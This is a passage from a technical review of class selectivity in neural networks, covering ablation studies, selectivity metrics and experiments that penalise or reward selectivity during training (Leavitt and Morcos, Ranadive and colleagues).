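How much selectivity matters can also depend on training. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compared a standard image network with a "biomimetic" one, whose training imitated early visual experience. Researchers removed the first-layer filters that were least or most sensitive to colour and, separately, those least or most sensitive to fine detail. Whether they removed the least or the most sensitive filters made more difference in the biomimetic network.

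The index also ignores the size of activations. A unit that outputs 0.001 for dogs and 0 for everything else has an index of 1, but it contributes almost nothing unless its outgoing weights are huge. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found that removing highly selective units from image networks had no clear effect, and that selectivity combined with average activity predicted damage better. However, the harmless rescaling described earlier can make average activity arbitrarily large or small. Multiplying average activity by the size of the outgoing weights would avoid this.

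### Ablation in transformers

Recent work on transformers mostly tests whether removing the neurons associated with a task specifically harms performance on that task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on six language models and 46 tasks, removing the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Removing the neurons for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models then made grammatical errors, but their reasoning stayed largely intact. Removing neurons for physical reasoning instead led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

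However, the study ranked neurons by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's answers. It is not very surprising that removing neurons chosen this way harms similar tasks. The small effect on other tasks is more informative because it suggests that these neurons are fairly specialised.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studied models that judge from recorded speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. In one of its most striking results, removing a chosen 0.5% of the feedforward neurons in Kimi-Audio flipped 88% of the model's correct "unimpaired" judgements, while removing random sets of the same size from the same layers flipped 16%. The paper notes that the random sets weren't matched to the chosen neurons for activity. Given what Hayne and colleagues found, some of the difference could come from activity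 instead of selectivity.

Overall scores can mislead in language models too. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers removed neurons selective for a semantic role, such as the agent (whoever performs an action), before fine-tuning the model. In the largest model, removing the agent neurons raised the overall score from 5.4% to 11.2%, which the paper attributes to interference between roles. But over half of the test examples involve a single role, the "theme", so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on agents. The scores are also very low and come from one run each, so chance may explain some of the change.

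### Do networks with more selective units generalise better?

To investigate this, researchers have to compare whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without. The networks with batch normalisation had less selective feature maps but more mutual information, and they withstood ablation better. Morcos and colleagues suggest that lower selectivity may partly explain why batch normalisation helps networks generalise. But batch normalisation changes many other things, so comparing these eight networks can't isolate the effect of selectivity.

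Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet and found that removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes by less. Overall accuracy was about the same, so spreading class information over more units apparently neither helped nor hurt. Using dropout in the last convolutional layer spread the information much further, and accuracy was 2% lower.

Whether batch normalisation lowers selectivity depends on how selectivity is measured. Amjad and colleagues found higher Kullback-Leibler selectivity in networks trained with batch normalisation and dropout, partly because more neurons were active in these networks.

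In Network Dissection, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that networks with more concept detectors did better on a separate task, recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues object that this result is based on the number of detectors rather than the proportion of units that are detectors. A larger network will have more detectors even if the same fraction of its units are selective, and it may do better because of its size.

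Model size complicates the question further. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of neurons with close counterparts in other models grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many of these shared neurons, so their share of the total would fall by half or more. The shared neurons become more selective in larger models, while the other neurons, which make up a growing share, stay less selective. Larger models generally predict better, so better performance can go with shared neurons that are more selective but make up a smaller share of the model.

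### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

The clearest association between selectivity and better generalisation comes from a harder test, which uses combinations of object and viewing angle that never appeared in training. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained networks to identify both the object and the angle. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and another car only from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

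Selectivity alone isn't enough for this, because a neuron could respond to Thunderbirds from some angles but not others. Madan and colleagues therefore combined two scores, after scaling activations to lie between 0 and 1:

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest average response to the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Their selectivity score has the same form as the class selectivity index. For neurons that prefer a viewpoint, category and viewpoint swap roles. Suppose a neuron's average responses to Thunderbirds from three angles are 1, 1 and 0.4, and its average response to other cars is 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.4 and its specialisation is 0.49. If the third response were also 1, these scores would be 0.67, 1 and 0.82.

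Madan and colleagues increased the number of combinations in the training data while keeping the number of images fixed. Specialisation in the last convolutional layer rose, and so did accuracy on unseen combinations. Specialisation and accuracy were also higher when each task had its own network than when one network learned both tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network didn't close the accuracy gap.

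This association may not be causal, because more varied training data could improve both specialisation and accuracy. The score also uses responses to all combinations, apparently including the unseen ones. If the third angle in the example was missing from training, the weak response of 0.4 lowers the specialisation score and also makes a mistake more likely, so some of the correlation comes from how the score is calculated.

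Accuracy on familiar combinations moved in the opposite direction, falling as the training data became more varied. On these combinations, separate networks did as well as shared ones or slightly worse. Someone who tested only familiar combinations could conclude that specialisation goes with worse performance.

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper et al.) proposes a related mechanism, in which neurons tuned to features shared by familiar and unfamiliar objects help a network recognise the unfamiliar ones. Training on more objects improved generalisation, but only to orientations that were in-plane rotations of familiar ones.

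### Networks that depend on few units

Morcos and colleagues also measured how much a network relies on individual units, which they call "single directions". They removed units in random order, recorded training accuracy along the way and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. The two networks below are invented examples.

| Units removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
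| Robust network | 100% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Fragile network | 100% | 70% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 0.43 |

Networks trained on random labels were more fragile when units were removed than those trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues expected this because memorising examples should take up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so removing a random unit is more likely to do damage.

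The pattern also held without wrong labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best were more robust than the five that generalised worst. In a further 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914.

This could help people choose training settings without a test set. Morcos and colleagues repeatedly selected 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area each time.

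| The chosen setting was among the | With the area | With a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| Best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was only 1 percentage point below the best setting's. The area also correlated negatively with test loss (−0.728) during the training of a single CIFAR-10 network.

The figure of 0.914 measures reliance on units, not selectivity. The area calculation doesn't use the selectivity index, and the example of duplicated detectors shows that networks with equally selective units can be robust or fragile.

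There are other reasons for caution. The learning rate varied within both the set of 200 networks and the set of 192, so it could have affected robustness and test accuracy separately. Networks trained on random labels were also more sensitive to random noise added to all their units at once, so they may be fragile in general rather than especially dependent on single units. Dropout can also make the measure misleading, because even networks trained on random labels tolerated losing as many units as dropout had removed during training, and deteriorated quickly only beyond that point.

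A network can also withstand the random removal of neurons and still depend on a few particular ones. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranked neurons in models that process images and text by combining the sizes of their activations and gradients. Removing a few of the top-ranked neurons made the models produce meaningless output. Random removal would rarely eliminate such a set early on, so a large area doesn't rule out this weakness.

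### Redundancy, compensation and the replacement value

Ablating one unit at a time can miss important units that have backups. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Amjad and colleagues studied, 100 of the 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but it took removing about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. They also cite work by Meyes and colleagues in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately.

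Unselective neurons can also matter. Suppose two neurons are each active for half the inputs, and the class is "yes" when exactly one of them is active. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron has a selectivity index of 0 and no mutual information with the class. Together they determine the class completely, but if either one is removed, the other predicts it no better than chance.

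Other layers may also compensate for the damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing neurons associated with syntax lowered accuracy in ordinary models by at most about 3%, and that later layers helped the models recover from damage to early ones. Compensation can also develop during training. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, single units there became less important to particular classes, but units in the fourth layer became more important.

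Researchers also have to choose what value replaces a unit's output. Neurons n1 and n2 from the earlier sections show how much this choice can matter. Neuron n1 outputs 4 for the two class A inputs and 0 for the other four, while n2 always outputs 2.

| Neuron | Selectivity index | Inputs affected by ablation to zero | Inputs affected by ablation to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
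| n2 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Zeroing n2 changes what the next layer receives for every input, although n2 carries no information about the input. This can make unselective neurons look important. Fixing n1 at its mean of 1.33 makes it weakly active for classes that don't normally activate it, which can make selective neurons look important.

Morcos and colleagues chose zero because it did less damage, but Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce this difference consistently. In their networks, which value did less damage depended on the nonlinearity, the training method, the layer and the order of removal. A correlation between selectivity and damage is therefore more convincing if it holds for both replacement values.

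Ablation also removes a unit only after the other units have adapted to it during training. The network may depend on its selective units for this reason alone, even if it could have learned the task equally well without them.

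## Training networks to be more or less selective

Researchers can test whether a network needs selective units to learn by discouraging selectivity during training. Leavitt and Morcos did this in *Selectivity considered harmful*, using the class selectivity index as a penalty or a reward. Because they controlled its strength and repeated each setting with several random seeds, they could attribute differences in accuracy to the penalty. It is harder to attribute those differences to selectivity itself, because a penalty can also change other properties of the network.

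### The loss with a selectivity term

The training loss has one extra term:

loss = cross-entropy − *α* · *S*

The loss is the cross-entropy minus *α* times *S*, the average class selectivity index of the hidden units. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Training minimises the loss, so a negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. With a cross-entropy of 1.2 and an *S* of 0.35, the loss is 1.55 for *α* = −1 and 0.85 for *α* = 1. Setting *α* to 0 gives ordinary training.

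The index suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the activations, so its gradient with respect to each weight can be computed during training. Precision, by contrast, changes only when the order of images in a unit's ranking changes.

To calculate *S*, one averages the index over the units in each layer, then averages over the layers. Suppose a layer of 64 units has an average index of 0.2 and a layer of 512 units has an average of 0.6. *S* is then 0.4, whereas a single average over all 576 units would be 0.56. Averaging in two steps stops the later layers, which usually have more units, from dominating. It also gives each unit in the narrow layer eight times as much influence on *S* as a unit in the wide one, so the penalty affects individual units more strongly in narrow layers.

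The output layer is exempt because its units have to be selective for their classes. During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each batch of images, with about 20 images per class for ResNet18. The selectivity figures below come from the whole test set.

### Lowering selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They used five random seeds per setting for ResNet50 and 20 for the other networks. The table shows some of the results for negative values of *α*.

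| Network | Mean index, ordinary training | Mean index, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

ResNet18 was most accurate at *α* = −1, reaching 53.6%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training. With 20 seeds per setting, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy was higher than after ordinary training for every value of *α* tested from −0.1 to −2.5, and was lower only when the mean index dropped to about 0.10 or less. ResNet50 also gained more than 1 percentage point.

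Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in the CIFAR-10 networks. In ResNet20, selectivity could be cut 2.5-fold with no measurable loss of accuracy. The paper also states that ResNet20 learns over three times as much selectivity as it needs for maximum accuracy, though its accuracy was already slightly but significantly lower when selectivity was cut by that much. In VGG16, even the weakest penalty on selectivity lowered accuracy by a small but significant amount.

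The mean index is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. ResNet18 was about equally accurate at 0.35 and 0.12, and more accurate in between.

### Raising selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet18, the drop was significant at the smallest reward tested, *α* = 0.1, and accuracy fell to about 25% at *α* = 5. ResNet20 had lost 5 points of accuracy by *α* = 0.7.

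A penalty and a reward of the same strength may change selectivity by different amounts, so comparing them can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos's second set of graphs avoids this problem by plotting accuracy against the selectivity index itself. These graphs also show that raising selectivity harms accuracy much more than lowering it does.

Part of the harm may come from requiring selectivity in every hidden layer. Some layers of ResNet18 have only 64 feature maps. If each map responded to a single class, such a layer could respond to at most 64 of the 200 classes. It would also lose detectors for edges or colours, which are useful for many classes. The experiments show that pushing each unit towards a single class is harmful, but a network might still benefit from a few highly selective units in the right places.

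Leavitt and Morcos also applied the term to only the first three or the last three layers. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both cases, even in the last layers, where it might be expected to help. Penalising it in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best, and lowered ResNet20's. Penalising it in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. Class selectivity thus seems less necessary in early layers, although the accuracies plotted for ResNet18 reach only about 52%. Most of the 2-point gain apparently required penalising selectivity in more of the network.

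### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

The earlier example with two neurons showed that rotating activations can lower a neuron's index from 1 to 0 without losing information. A penalised network could in principle do the same, making each unit unselective while combinations of units stay as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos looked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of activations differ after allowing for rotations and other reversible linear changes. For each setting, they compared the 20 penalised networks with each other (190 pairs) and with the 20 ordinary networks (400 pairs). If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be about the same. But penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other at every strength tested in ResNet20, and at every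 strength except the weakest in ResNet18, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations. This test can't identify what else changed, and it may not have been selectivity.

In a second, more direct test, they searched for the rotation of each layer that maximized the average index, then measured the index along the new directions on test images. They allowed only rotations (strictly, orthonormal transformations) because otherwise the search could choose the single most selective direction every time. The highest index they found fell as the penalty became stronger, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

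In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was about the same whatever the strength of the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using a weighted sum of the activations it receives. In these layers, the penalty may have done more to spread selectivity across several units than to remove it.

The result of this search, which Leavitt and Morcos call an upper bound, is an estimate that could be too low. Rotated activations can be negative, but the index requires non-negative ones, so they subtracted each direction's minimum value from all its activations. Suppose a direction averages 1 for one class and 0 for the others, but a single image gives −4. After the subtraction, the averages are 5 and 4, so this one image lowers the index from 1 to 0.11.

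### Precision and sparse units

Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, because if the penalty affected only the index, the results might depend on a quirk of its formula. They used as many top images as each class has in the test set (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet). Precision generally rose and fell with the index, except under large rewards in ResNet20, probably because units became sparse.

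Sparsity matters, for example, when a unit responds to only some of the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set and to nothing else. Its top 1,000 images must then include some with zero activation, which the table assumes are selected at random.

| Cats the unit responds to | Share of all inputs giving zero | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 95% | 1 | 0.53 |
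| 1,000 | 90% | 1 | 1 |

A unit with a selectivity index of 1 can become sparser and keep that index while its precision falls towards 0.1, the level expected by chance. Rewarding a high index therefore doesn't stop a unit from failing to respond to most of its preferred class.

Sparsity and selectivity are also linked by definition. A unit with a selectivity index of exactly 1 must output zero for every class but one. With 10 equally common classes, that is at least 90% of inputs, and with 200, at least 99.5%. A slightly lower index allows small nonzero activations for the other classes. At 0.9, their average is about 5% of the average for the preferred class.

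Leavitt and Morcos conclude that sparsity doesn't explain the fall in accuracy when selectivity was rewarded. In ResNet20 at *α* = 0.7, accuracy had fallen by 5 points, but most units were still active for more than 80% of inputs. In ResNet18, the share of units that were silent for at least half the inputs exceeded 10% only at *α* = 10 or above.

That conclusion holds when sparsity is defined by silent units. But a unit here is a whole feature map, which counts as active if any position in it is above zero. A map could therefore be nearly silent for most images and still count as active. The Gini index, or another measure that accounts for the size of activations, would detect this better.

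### What else the penalty changes

Adding a constant to a unit's activations could reduce the penalty without making the unit any less informative. This wouldn't change how images rank by activation, so the unit's precision would stay the same. Training with the penalty lowered both precision and mutual information with the class, so added constants can't be the only change.

Leavitt and Morcos also tried penalising a different measure, *d*′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

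*d*′ = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / √(½(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

Here *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of the activations for the preferred class and for the others. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change *d*′. Across units, *d*′ correlated strongly with the index, at 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. As with the index, rewarding *d*′ quickly lowered accuracy and penalising it had milder effects. But penalising *d*′ did not improve ResNet18's accuracy.

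This weakens the claim that ordinary levels of selectivity impair networks' performance. If the 2-point gain came from making units worse at distinguishing classes, a penalty on *d*′ should probably have produced some gain too. The finding that networks can function with much less selectivity is better supported because it holds for both measures.

The gain could also come from regularisation in general, since many penalties improve test accuracy by making it harder for a network to memorise its training data. Leavitt and Morcos kept weight decay at 0.0001 throughout, so it is unclear whether a better-tuned value would have given ResNet18 the same 2-point gain. The selectivity penalty has one advantage over the sparsity penalty of Huesmann and colleagues. A network can satisfy the sparsity penalty by shrinking its outputs, but shrinking a unit's activations doesn't lower its class selectivity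 index, because the index is scale-invariant.

The term also affected training speed. ResNet18 normally took about 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best test accuracy, but took up to 51 with *α* between −2 and 1. Outside that range, training often took more than 1.5 times as long as usual, or varied greatly between seeds.

Rewarding selectivity also killed many units in ResNet20. Dead units have an index of 0, so a large reward could lower the average index instead of raising it. To test whether dead units caused the loss of accuracy, Leavitt and Morcos switched to leaky ReLU, which outputs a small negative number instead of zero when its input is negative. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed as the reward increased.

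Nearly every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training, so the reward does not generally lock units into the class they happen to prefer at the start. Introducing the reward gradually over the first five epochs slightly reduced the harm, which suggests that a little of it came from pushing networks in a bad direction early on.

### Selectivity in the first epochs

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks develop class selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they trained ten ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet dataset for 90 epochs and measured the selectivity index after every epoch.

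In a ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply in all four main groups of layers during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches, or about a fifth of the training images. In the first three groups, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off, while in the last group it stayed high. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the earlier groups of a trained network as a vestige of this early phase.

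They then ablated units at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the results with ablation in random order. In the first three groups, removing selective units did more harm in the early epochs than later, though this was less clear in the second group. Removing random units still did more harm than removing selective ones at every epoch in these groups. In the last group, removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training.

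To test whether the early rise is useful, Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to the first three groups over different periods. The table gives the results for a very strong penalty, *α* = −20.

| Period of the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start onwards | Clearly lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovers by about epoch 20 |
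| From the end of the first epoch onwards | Little or no effect |
| From the end of the fifth epoch onwards | Little or no effect |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the penalty was applied during the first epoch. Suppressing selectivity from the first epoch onwards did lasting damage, but suppressing it only after that epoch did almost none. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training.

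The networks in the second row were also penalized during the first epoch, yet they recovered once the penalty was removed. Missing the early rise is therefore not enough to cause permanent damage. A more cautious reading is that a network needs some period in which it can become selective without penalty, and that this period can come after the first epoch.

The strength of the penalty also matters. At the start of training, a classifier with 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about ln 1,000 = 6.9. With *α* = −20 and an average index of 0.3, the penalty adds 6, which is almost as large as the task loss. A penalty this large might disrupt early learning for reasons that have little to do with class selectivity. At *α* = −1, results differed little whether the penalty began at the start, began after five epochs, or was absent. The damage appeared at −5 and was much greater at −10 and −20.

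Results from smaller networks also raise doubts about whether the early peak matters. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two groups of layers, but suppressing selectivity from the start still did more harm than suppressing it from the fifth epoch.

Ranadive and colleagues found that the activations of early and late layers were very similar in the first few epochs, which they take as a sign that the network is still close to linear. They speculate that selectivity may help at this stage because later layers can use class-selective units in earlier layers as a crude shortcut to the answer. But rewarding selectivity during the first epoch or the first four epochs lowered accuracy at every strength they tried.

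These experiments change the interpretation of the 2020 results. It is safer to call selectivity "unnecessary" for a trained network than for the process of training it. After the first epoch, a penalty can remove most of the selectivity in a network's early and middle layers while the network remains accurate, but the same penalty can be damaging if applied from the start. Some of the harm that Leavitt and Morcos found with very strong penalties may therefore have come from the first epoch.

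Second, lowering selectivity didn't clearly improve accuracy on ImageNet. A penalty of *α* = −1, which gave ResNet18 its best result on Tiny ImageNet, made little difference to ResNet-50. The replication isn't exact, because Ranadive and colleagues didn't apply the penalty to the last group of layers and stopped most of these runs at epoch 20. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that lowering selectivity generally improves accuracy.

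### Robustness and later work

Test accuracy is usually measured on ordinary images, and selectivity can affect accuracy differently on altered ones. In a 2020 follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos tested this in ResNet18 and ResNet20 using the same penalty. According to Ranadive and colleagues, lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic changes in the images, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. Lowering selectivity to improve accuracy could therefore make a network easier to attack.

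All these experiments used convolutional image classifiers. A brief search found no replications since 2024 on transformers or larger datasets. Researchers still use the index as a measurement, for example in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024), which studies image networks trained without labels.

Repeating the experiment on a language model would require choosing a set of labels, such as languages or topics. A penalty on selectivity for languages might leave selectivity for topics untouched, so good performance under that penalty would show only that the model can do without language-selective neurons. The index also doesn't work properly with negative activations, which the smooth activation functions in most current models can produce. A penalty based on *d*′ would avoid that problem.
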